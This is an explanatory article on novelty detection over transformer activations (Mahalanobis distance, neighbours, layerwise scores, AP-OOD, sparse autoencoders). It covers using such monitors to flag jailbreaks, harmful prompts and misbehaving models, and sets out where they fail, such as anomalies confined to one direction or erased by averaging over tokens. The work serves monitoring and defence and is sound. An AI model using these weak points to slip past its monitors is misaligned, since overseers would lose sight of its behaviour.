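# Novelty detection on the activations of transformer models

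## What are activations, and when is a pattern of them unusual?

Novelty detection on activations is a family of methods for detecting when a neural network is processing an input unlike its usual ones. Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, turn their input into long lists of numbers, called activations, as they compute an answer. A novelty detector learns what the activations look like on a collection of familiar inputs, then flags later inputs whose activations are far from the familiar ones.

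Such a detector is appealing mainly because it needs no advance description of what might go wrong. Researchers have tried it on misspelt text and on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), and the same comparison can show whether retraining has changed a model's internals. To judge whether a new activation pattern indicates a new capability (something the model can reliably do when properly prompted, trained or equipped to try), we need to know what the detector's scores measure, and therefore what an activation is.

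### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that outside researchers can study because anyone can download its weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token of English averages 3.94 characters. The model replaces each token with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through 32 layers in turn.

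Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. After layer L, the vector for one token is

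x(L) = e + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

where e is the token's starting vector, and a and m are what the attention part and the perceptron of each layer added.

An activation is the vector a transformer computes for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the model's 32 layers produce 131,072 numbers per token and about 131 million for a 1,000-token prompt. A detector therefore works on one layer or combines scores from several, and it must also reduce many tokens to one decision per input.

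The individual numbers mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect one particular number of the 4,096 to represent French. Information is in directions, which are combinations of many numbers, and an activation can be unusual even when each of its numbers looks normal. Similarly, many people are 1.90 m tall and many weigh 50 kg, but hardly anyone who is 1.90 m tall weighs 50 kg.

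### From a score to a flag

The reference set consists of the familiar inputs whose activations define what counts as usual. The detector gives each input a novelty score, which increases as the input's activations get further from those of the reference set. Somebody picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it.

Suppose five ordinary inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five unusual ones score 3.5, 5, 6, 8 and 9. A threshold of 4.5 catches every unusual input except the one at 3.5, so the true-positive rate (TPR) is 4/5. It also flags the ordinary input at 7, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 1/5. Raising the threshold to 7.5 reduces the FPR to 0, but it also reduces the TPR to 2/5, because only the unusual inputs at 8 and 9 are still flagged.

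Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random unusual input scores higher than a random ordinary one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The toy example has 25 pairs of one unusual and one ordinary input. The unusual score of 3.5 is higher than three of the ordinary scores, 5 and 6 are each higher than four, and 8 and 9 are each higher than all five. The unusual input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

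A stricter measure is the TPR at 5% FPR, which is the share of unusual inputs the detector catches when the threshold is set so that only 5% of ordinary inputs raise a flag. (With only five ordinary inputs, the closest possible FPR that doesn't exceed 5% is zero, which gives a TPR of 2/5.) A detector can do well on AUROC and poorly on this measure, which is more informative for anyone who has to read the flags. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested detectors on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using images of house numbers as the unusual inputs. A detector that used the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 32% of the house numbers at 5% FPR. The paper's own method reached 0.99 and 96%.

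The names of these measures are confusing. Lee and colleagues count ordinary inputs as the "positives", so they report the same quantity as a true-negative rate at 95% TPR. Elsewhere, "FPR95" can mean the share of unusual inputs that pass as ordinary when 95% of ordinary inputs pass, in which case lower is better.

### Odd inputs, drifting populations and kinds of shift

A single strange input is weak evidence that anything has changed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution. Say a service receives 1,000 prompts a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 5%. The detector will raise about 50 flags on a normal day, give or take about 7 if the prompts are independent. If it raises 200, the population of inputs has almost certainly changed, even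 though no single flag could have shown that.

The mix of prompts can also change a great deal while every individual prompt still looks familiar. This happens if, for example, legal questions go from 5% of the traffic to more than half, and the reference set already held some legal questions. Detecting this kind of change requires comparing whole batches of scores or activations.

Researchers also sort shifts by what changes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines a covariate shift as one in which the inputs change but the rule that connects an input to its correct label stays the same. A semantic shift introduces classes that never appeared in training. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives examples of both in text, using the name "background shift" for changes of style or domain. Going from film reviews to book reviews is a background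 shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift.

The distinction matters because a detector can work well on one kind of shift and poorly on the other. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Neither is an activation score. When film reviews were the familiar text and reviews of local businesses were the new text, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 and confidence had 0.58. When the new texts were about unseen news topics, perplexity fell to 0.60 and confidence did better, at 0.79. Confidence depends only on the features that help to choose a label, so a change of genre hardly affects it, while perplexity responds to everything in the text. Detectors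 that use activations can be just as uneven. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) measures how smoothly a transformer's representations change between layers. Its detector outperformed all the others it was compared with on background shift, but did worse than some of them on semantic shift.

Both definitions depend on labels, but a chatbot has no fixed list of them. The terms therefore apply only loosely to a general language model. One roughly means new wording or format, and the other means new subject matter or a new kind of request.

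Inputs from outside the reference distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). They are near-OOD if they resemble the reference set and far-OOD if they don't, and near-OOD inputs can be much harder to detect. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested detectors on a model that summarises BBC news. A standard distance score separated BBC articles from chat dialogues almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), but separated them from CNN articles much less well (0.69). At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught more than 99% of the dialogues and about 8% of the CNN articles. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a smaller gap with a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. Tweets were easier to detect (0.80) than weblogs (0.61), whose style is closer to newswire.

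Near-OOD inputs can still cause failures. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles commonly outputs "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

### Out of which distribution?

Formally, an input x is out-of-distribution (OOD) when p(x) < ε, where p is the distribution of normal inputs and ε is a small cut-off. For a classifier of ten kinds of photograph, p is the distribution the training photographs came from, and anyone with the dataset can sample from it. But for a language model, it is hard to say what p should be.

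Unusual inputs are hard to define partly because language models train on such broad data. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes that training corpora are so large that it is hard to say what a model has not seen, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in-distribution and OOD blurry for the same reason. Typos, legal Latin and cooking recipes, for example, are all common on the web. Even a test set that its makers believe is new may have appeared in the pretraining data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) therefore concludes that a drop in performance on such a test reflects its distance from everything the model has trained on, which may have little to do with the dataset the researcher had in mind.

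The training text is also mostly unpublished. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text and a rough breakdown (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text), but this isn't enough to check whether a given sentence was included. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, although the index also changed its indicators and its list of companies, which may explain some of the fall.

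Researchers have found two ways around this. One is to train a small model on data controlled closely enough that we know what is new to it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on stories generated by GPT-4. They fed it single characters so that a misspelling could not change how the text split into tokens. The stories should contain essentially no typos, so a typo is new to this model by construction, which we can't assume for Llama.

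The other way, and the only one available for a large model, is to choose a reference to use instead of the training distribution. In practice, "OOD" then means irrelevant to the main task, or well outside some set of normal inputs. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) makes the choice explicit. Its score compares a model fine-tuned on a chosen domain, which represents familiar inputs, with the pretrained original, which represents everything else.

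Every novelty score is relative to its reference set. A Python error message is novel next to a thousand medical questions and ordinary next to a thousand posts from a programming forum, though the model and the activations are the same. A broad set tends to make everything look ordinary, while a narrow one flags harmless changes of topic. A good reference set also goes out of date, because the prompts, tools and users' goals keep changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares robustness for such models to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed classifier, which seems right for novelty detection as well.

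### A new input or a new model

Most work on novelty detection keeps the model fixed and examines its activations on new inputs. In the typo experiment of Suresh and colleagues, for example, the model has the same weights for the clean story and the misspelt one, so any difference in the activations comes from the text.

Novelty detection can also compare two versions of a model on the same inputs. A developer runs the same 10,000 prompts through a model before and after retraining, then checks whether the later activations fall outside the range of the earlier ones. Because the prompts are the same, any difference must come from the weights. If the prompts have changed too, activations flagged as unusual could result from either change.

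The rotation argument also applies to comparisons between two models. Two models could behave identically while one's residual stream is a rotated copy of the other's, and a naive distance score would then be high for nearly every activation. The comparison is safest between a model and a lightly retrained version of it, whose internal directions have probably not moved much. Even then, some of the measured novelty may be a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

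### The contrast with linear probes

A linear probe also works on activations, but it needs labelled examples of what it should find. To build a probe for deceptive answers, someone has to collect deceptive and honest answers, record the activations x on both, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for deception and low for honesty. A novelty detector needs only ordinary examples, which helps when unusual ones are rare. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of factory machines, where hours of normal operation are easy to record but defects are infrequent.

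Without labels, the detector cannot identify which directions matter. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this on image classifiers. When they used examples of the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful directions, the AUROC of a distance score rose by more than 10 points on average (on a scale of 100). But directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. They also trained an "oracle", a linear classifier fitted to the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which is effectively a linear probe. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They treat its remaining error as a lower bound on the error of any detector that uses those activations. That may be slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might do better than a straight one, but a detector without labels is unlikely to beat the oracle.

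When a probe fires, its builder also knows what it was meant to detect, such as deception, even if the detection is wrong. A novelty flag means only that the activation is far from the reference set, so someone still has to find out why.

### Early history

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel set the baseline with softmax confidence, the probability a classifier gives to its top answer, which tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". In 2018, Lee and colleagues used the internal activations of image classifiers instead of the output, and scored them by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*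 (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied the same distance to transformers that sort users' requests by intent, and it beat the other methods by 1 to 5% in AUROC on three datasets.

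## How is distance from familiar activations turned into a score?

Turning a prompt's activations into a single novelty score requires deciding which activations to use, how to describe their usual range, and how to measure departures from it.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, give a typical recipe. They worked with a model that summarises BBC news articles, and went through four steps:

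1. Take the activations at the final layer of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the article.
2. Average them over all the article's tokens, which leaves one vector per article.
3. Do this for 10,000 familiar articles, and compute the mean of the 10,000 vectors and how they vary around it.
4. Score each new article by how far its vector lies from that mean, relative to the usual variation.

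Each step could have gone differently, and the choices affect the result a great deal.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Detectors usually use the final layer, but for text it is seldom the best. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2023) computed three scores at every layer of a text classifier. The AUROC varied widely between layers, and the pattern depended on the unfamiliar dataset. In image models, the last layer was usually the best. Picking the best layer requires examples of the unusual inputs, and not needing such examples is a novelty detector's main advantage over a linear probe.

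The score also depends on which token's vector is used. In a model like Llama, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. That makes it a natural choice, and scoring a single vector takes little compute. But this vector mostly serves to predict the next token, so it may retain little trace of something odd in the middle of a long prompt.

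Averaging over tokens uses the whole prompt but dilutes anything local. Suppose one token in 1,000 is ten standard deviations out in some direction. If the tokens vary independently, the average moves by only 10/√1000, or about 0.3, of its own standard deviations. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score preserves local oddities, but gives each prompt 1,000 chances of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, about 63% of ordinary 1,000-token prompts will contain at least one that does.

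A detector can also use the activations the model produces while it writes its answer. On CNN articles, Ren and colleagues (2022) found that the AUROC of the distance score rose from 0.65 on the input to 0.94 on the output. They suggest that poor summaries look very different from good ones. But when Hofmann and colleagues ran a similar test, the output score reached an AUROC of only 0.63. The gap may be due to the reference sets, since Ren and colleagues fitted their output distribution to summaries written by people, while Hofmann and colleagues describe vectors that the model generates itself.

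### Mahalanobis distance

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so ordinary distance is a poor guide to what is unusual. Mahalanobis distance, D, corrects for this:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new activation and μ is the mean of the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each number in the activations, and its other entries give how much each pair of numbers varies together.

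In a two-dimensional example, the reference set has a mean of zero, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (4, 0) has D² = 16/4 = 4, so D = 2. The point (0, 2) is half as far from the mean, but it has D² = 4/0.25 = 16, so D = 4. Its D is larger because the reference set varies much less in the second dimension.

The off-diagonal entries deal with cases like the very tall, very light person. If height and weight each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) has D ≈ 1.0, while (1, −1) has D ≈ 4.5 because it goes against the correlation.

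It helps to rewrite the formula, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, do. We can rotate the coordinates so that the reference set has no correlations left between them. If λᵢ is the variance in direction i and lᵢ is how far x lies from the mean in that direction, then

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

where d is the number of dimensions. So D² counts how many standard deviations out the input is in each direction, squares the counts and adds them up. Every direction has the same weight, however little the reference set varies in it. Rotating the whole space changes nothing either, as long as we compute μ and Σ in the rotated space as well, which is useful when the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own.

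For classifiers, Lee and colleagues computed a separate mean for each class, pooled the variation within classes into one shared Σ, and used the distance to the nearest mean as the score. A general language model has no classes, so Ren and colleagues (2022) used a single mean.

If the reference activations follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions), D² directly measures how improbable x is. Real activations often don't follow one. In the image classifiers studied in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), one with 87.1% accuracy caught only 42% of unfamiliar photographs at a 5% false-positive rate, while a slightly less accurate one (84.5%) caught 69%. In the first model, the lengths of the activation vectors varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, and the score largely followed length, with longer vectors scoring higher whether or not the image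 was familiar. This also explains why such detectors can miss a plain black image, which produces small activations and therefore a low score. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models.

How well the score works therefore depends on the model as well as the formula. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz reach the same conclusion in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. Across a wide range of vision models, they found that detection performance varied substantially with the pretraining data and the fine-tuning method.

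### Subtracting a background

Many directions in an activation are unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar, but they still add to D². Ren and colleagues (2021) studied this in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using images from the related CIFAR-10 set as the unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar images lay clearly further out than familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions showed no difference, but together they added so much to D² that the AUROC was only 0.75.

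Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a broad background set:

relative score = D²(reference) − D²

Suppose both sets have mean zero, and the reference set has a variance of 1 in each of two directions. The background has a variance of 25 in the first direction, which might reflect topic, and 1 in the second, which might reflect formatting. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a plain D² of 16. Subtracting the squared distance to the background gives 16 − 16/25 = 15.36 for (4, 0) and 16 − 16 = 0 for (0, 4). Only the change in topic raises the score, because formatting varies equally in both sets.

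The 2021 paper used the whole training set, ignoring class labels, as the background. Subtracting the distance to this background raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the photographs, and from 0.75 to 0.92 for BERT, an early transformer, on requests to a virtual assistant. After BERT was fine-tuned on the task, the plain distance reached 0.98 and the subtraction no longer helped. The paper conjectures that fine-tuning removes most of the irrelevant directions.

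For language models that generate text, Ren and colleagues (2022) instead used a large outside sample of web text, C4, as the background. The AUROC for CNN articles rose from 0.65 to 0.83. A simple classifier trained to tell BBC vectors from web vectors did even better (0.997), but it gave articles from other publishers much the same scores as chat dialogues. The relative distance placed those articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which is more useful for measuring how far an input is from familiar text.

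Because relative distance subtracts one distance from another, an input that is equally strange to both sets scores zero, as the point (0, 4) shows. Relative distance is therefore a good way to detect that a BBC summariser has received some other familiar kind of text, but a questionable way to detect something that neither set contains. It can also do worse than plain distance in milder cases. In a translation model, plain distance barely separated legal texts from the training data (0.51), and relative distance did worse than guessing (0.39). The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

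### What thousands of dimensions do to the distance

Suppose the reference activations are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and we know μ and Σ exactly. For an ordinary input, each direction adds 1 to D² on average, so D² is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, but this doesn't change the result because the formula rescales every direction to the same spread.

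An input might be ordinary in 4,095 directions and ten standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one. This would be obvious to anyone who looked at that direction alone, but it adds only about 10² = 100 to D², hardly more than the normal fluctuation in D². At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector would catch about 30% of such inputs.

In practice we don't know Σ either, and have to estimate it from n reference points. An estimate from too few points makes some directions look much quieter than they are, and the formula then divides by those small variances. For Gaussian data, the average D² of a fresh ordinary point is about

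d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

With d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, that is 5.5 times d, or about 22,700. The reference points average only about 4,096 because Σ was fitted to them. If we set a threshold from their distances, nearly every new input would exceed it, even ordinary ones.

The error comes from misestimated variances. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, estimates from 5,000 points in 4,096 dimensions will range from about 0.009 to about 3.6. In the directions with the smallest estimates, the detector multiplies harmless fluctuations by more than 100. When n is no larger than d, the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions, so Σ has no inverse and the score can't be computed.

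More data solves this problem. Ren and colleagues (2022) used 100,000 sentences to fit their translation model's 512-dimensional vectors, for which the formula gives an inflation of only about 0.5%. But the points need to be reasonably independent. Fifty prompts of 100 tokens each provide 5,000 activations, but far less information than 5,000 activations from separate prompts.

### Shrinkage, fewer dimensions and held-out thresholds

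When more data isn't available, one remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance S with a simpler matrix:

Σ = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. In the example above, α = 0.1 raises the smallest estimated variance from 0.009 to about 0.11, so the largest multiplication factor falls from more than 100 to about 9. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which several detectors use, calculates a suitable α from the data. A more drastic version keeps only the diagonal of S. It needs few examples but ignores correlations, so it would give (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score in the earlier example. Unlike the full distance, it also depends on the model's arbitrary coordinates.

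Another remedy is to keep fewer dimensions, usually those in which the reference set varies most. With 50 directions, an ordinary D² is about 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The same ten-standard-deviation shift still adds 100, which now stands out, if its direction is among the 50.

The evidence conflicts on whether high-variance or low-variance directions better reveal novelty. The photographs in the 2021 paper differed mainly in the high-variance directions. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) argue that, in their setting, a misbehaving model's most informative changes occur in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs. If they are right, keeping only the top 50 directions would discard the signal, and heavy shrinkage would weaken it. A sparse autoencoder offers a different set of directions,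 learned from data instead of ranked by variance.

The threshold should be set using ordinary inputs that were not used to fit μ and Σ. If 5% of those score above 24,000, then 24,000 is the right threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, however inflated the scores are. This corrects the false-positive rate but does not restore the lost sensitivity. With 5,000 reference points, the ten-standard-deviation shift adds about 550 to a score that fluctuates by about 1,200. Relative to the fluctuation, that is less than half the increase we saw when we knew Σ exactly.

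### Neighbours, mixtures and boundaries

Mahalanobis distance assumes that familiar activations form one cloud around a centre. Suppose the reference set is half Python code and half recipes, which form clusters at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are no familiar activations. An input there gets D = 0, while a typical recipe gets D ≈ 1.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem by using the distance from x to the closest reference activation, or to the k-th closest, so a point in the empty middle scores high. This requires no assumption about the shape of the cloud, but the reference set must cover every familiar region densely and plain distance must be meaningful.

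Both assumptions get harder to satisfy as dimensions increase. Two ordinary points from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension are about 90 apart, give or take 1, so the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point. Real activations are less evenly spread, which helps, but in summarisation tests by Hofmann and colleagues, neighbour distance still did worse than Mahalanobis distance on the input, though slightly better on the output.

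The older local outlier factor method also uses neighbours but adjusts for density. It compares the density of points around x with the density around x's neighbours. A gap that is normal among varied web text can then count as large among near-identical form letters. The method assumes that familiar regions differ in density, and that k is large enough to estimate density but small enough that the neighbours all come from one region.

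A Gaussian mixture describes the reference set as several clouds, each with its own mean and covariance, and scores x by its probability under the whole mixture. This suits the Python and recipes well. But each cloud needs enough points to estimate its own covariance, which makes the shortage of data worse, and someone has to choose the number of clouds. Müller and Hein report that attempts to fit mixtures to existing large image classifiers, without changing their training, have so far failed.

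A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary instead. It measures the similarity between x and a subset of the reference points, sums these similarities using learned weights, and flags x if the total falls below a cut-off. The user sets roughly what share of the reference points may fall outside the boundary. The boundary can have almost any shape, but the result depends heavily on how quickly similarity declines with distance. If it declines too quickly, the boundary closes around individual reference points and everything new falls outside, while too slow a decline produces one large blob. Deep SVDD, a related method, trains a small neural network to map familiar activations as close as possible to one central point and uses the distance from that point as the score.

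### Angles and LatentBiopsy

The length of a residual-stream vector tends to grow from layer to layer, since every layer adds to it. Some detectors therefore discard length and use only direction, so they miss inputs whose activations are unusual only in being much larger than normal.

LatentBiopsy is a very economical example. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, used it to look for harmful prompts with only 200 harmless ones as the reference set. It works at the last token of one layer. The method first finds the reference set's first principal component, c, which is the direction in which the 200 activations vary most. It then computes the angle between each activation x and c:

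θ = arccos(x·c / ‖x‖)

where c has length 1. The 200 harmless angles have some mean and standard deviation, and the score of a new prompt depends only on how many of those standard deviations its own angle is from the mean, in either direction. A model with 1,024 numbers per activation thus ends up with a one-dimensional detector, for which 200 examples are plenty.

Llorente-Saguer tested six versions of two small Qwen models (0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters). The AUROC for separating harmful from ordinary prompts was between 0.937 and 0.964, and harmful prompts scored above every harmless prompt that sounded aggressive. Detection worked about as well in the two versions whose ability to refuse had been removed. Using more than one principal component lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, as we would expect if the extra directions mostly added noise.

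The score had to be two-sided. Harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in one model family (about 1.80 radians against 1.18) but smaller angles in the other, so a rule that flagged only large angles would have failed.

The results may reflect the particular test prompts more than harmfulness. The harmful prompts' angles had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, against 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary prompts, and real harmful requests surely vary more than that. Llorente-Saguer thinks the spread is most likely so small because the harmful prompts, all from a collection called AdvBench, share a narrow template that gives them nearly identical final activations. A detector that recognises the template would get the same scores. The choice of layer also relied on the harmful test prompts, although this probably matters less, since the AUROC was above 0.88 at every layer.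 Another limitation is that both model families come from the same developer.

### Using several layers

Several detectors combine information from all layers, in different ways, because nobody knows in advance which layer will work best. Darrin and colleagues compute a score at each layer and combine the scores without using any examples of unusual inputs. They report results close to those of the best single layer chosen in hindsight.

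*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the activations themselves, weighting each layer by its importance, and computes one Mahalanobis distance in the combined space. This needs only one covariance matrix, but an anomaly confined to a layer with a low weight will hardly affect the distance.

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) also pools information from all the hidden layers, but replaces the distance with data depth, a measure of how central a point is. One way to compute depth is to project everything onto a random direction, count the reference points on either side of x, and take the smaller count as a fraction of the total. The average over many directions is close to one half for a point in the middle of the cloud and close to zero for one far outside. Computing it doesn't require assuming a Gaussian or inverting Σ. But a random direction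 in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so depth is likely to miss an input that is unusual in only one direction.

Other detectors look at what happens between layers. BLOOD, the detector mentioned earlier that measures how smoothly representations change, asks for no reference set. It estimates how much the next layer's output would change if we nudged the current activation slightly:

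φ = ‖J‖² = the sum of the squares of all entries of J

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's output with respect to the current activation. J is too large to compute in full, so BLOOD multiplies it by pairs of random vectors and averages the squared results, which gives the right answer on average. The idea is that training smooths the model's response around familiar inputs and leaves it rougher elsewhere. The training data thus serve as the reference set without anyone having to store them. When such data are available, they are still worth using: in tests on text classifiers with a large, varied corpus as the unfamiliar text, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than BLOOD in 15 of 16 cases.

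Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints, the method of Min and colleagues, applies a distance score to the changes between layers. If h(L) is the last token's vector after layer L, the method computes

δ(L) = h(L + 1) − h(L)

s(L) = ‖(δ(L) − μ(L)) / σ(L)‖

D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)]

The first line isolates what one layer added to the residual stream. The second computes a score for each layer, using a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance. It divides each of the several thousand numbers by its usual spread σ(L) on 200 clean examples, then takes the length of the result. The method then rescales the layer scores to a common range and collects them in a short list z, whose mean over the clean examples is z̄. The third line is an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on that list, where P is the inverse of a Ledoit–Wolf covariance matrix.

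This arrangement avoids most of the problems with high dimensions. The only full covariance matrix has 28 to 48 dimensions, one for each layer, and 200 examples are enough to estimate it with some shrinkage. The arrangement can also detect an unusual combination of layer scores when no single score is unusual. Its weak point is the second line, which ignores correlations within a layer and adds up thousands of numbers, so a change in a single direction can go undetected.

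To set the threshold, Min and colleagues left out each of the 200 clean examples in turn, refitted the last step on the other 199, and scored the omitted one. They aimed for a 10% false-positive rate and got averages of 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. One possible reason is that they still computed μ(L) and σ(L) from all 200 examples, so the omitted example was not entirely new to the detector.

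### When averaging erases the signal

Averaging over tokens can erase an anomaly entirely. Hofmann and colleagues give a toy example with two tokens per input and two numbers per token. In familiar inputs, one token is near (1, 1) and the other is near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar inputs, the tokens are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The unfamiliar tokens are far from the familiar ones, but both kinds of input average to about (0, 0). A detector that works on the averages therefore cannot separate them, whatever distance measure it uses.

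The AP-OOD method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned vector w, token t with activation x(t) gets a weight proportional to exp(β w·x(t)), where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point in the direction of w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar input's token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, and the dot product of w with the weighted average is about 1.9. For the unfamiliar input, both tokens get equal weight and the dot product is 0, so the two inputs are now easy to distinguish.

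The full method uses many such vectors. For each w, it squares the difference between the input's value and the value for the whole reference set, then adds up the squares. Training chooses vectors that make this total small for familiar inputs. A penalty keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would give every input the same score. With β = 0 and as many vectors as there are dimensions, all tokens get equal weight and the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

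Hofmann and colleagues compared the methods on the model trained to summarise BBC articles, using input activations and no examples of unfamiliar text. The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts that each method caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1% | 12% | 49% | 97% |
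| Mahalanobis | 8% | 36% | 98% | >99% |
| Deep SVDD | 26% | 64% | >99% | 99% |
| AP-OOD | 87% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first three scores are computed from plain averages. All three detect the dialogues, so the choice between them matters little for text that is very different from the reference set. For articles from other publishers, keeping more token-level information made a far bigger difference than changing the distance measure.

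The improvement was smaller for a translation model, where the share caught rose from 20% with Mahalanobis distance to 25% with AP-OOD, averaged over eight test sets. This model's inputs were single sentences, much shorter than articles, so averaging over tokens may have lost less information.

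## How do sparse autoencoders measure novelty?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It learns the directions that familiar activations tend to share, whereas Mahalanobis distance weights all directions equally. Many of the learned directions match concepts that people recognise. A detector can check how accurately the SAE reconstructs a new activation and how unusual the combination of directions is.

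### Encoder, decoder and features

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

The SAE learns the matrices W and D and the vector b during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a feature, a vector of length 1 in the activation space. The matching entry of z is the feature's strength, and a feature is active when its strength is above zero. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used an SAE from the company Goodfire that has 65,536 features for activations with 4,096 dimensions.

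Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The second is λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions. The same λ can have very different effects on different models, because the first term grows with the square of the activations' size, while the second grows only in proportion to it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) used values of λ from 0.01 to 700 for six language models, whose typical activation sizes differed by a factor of up to about 34.

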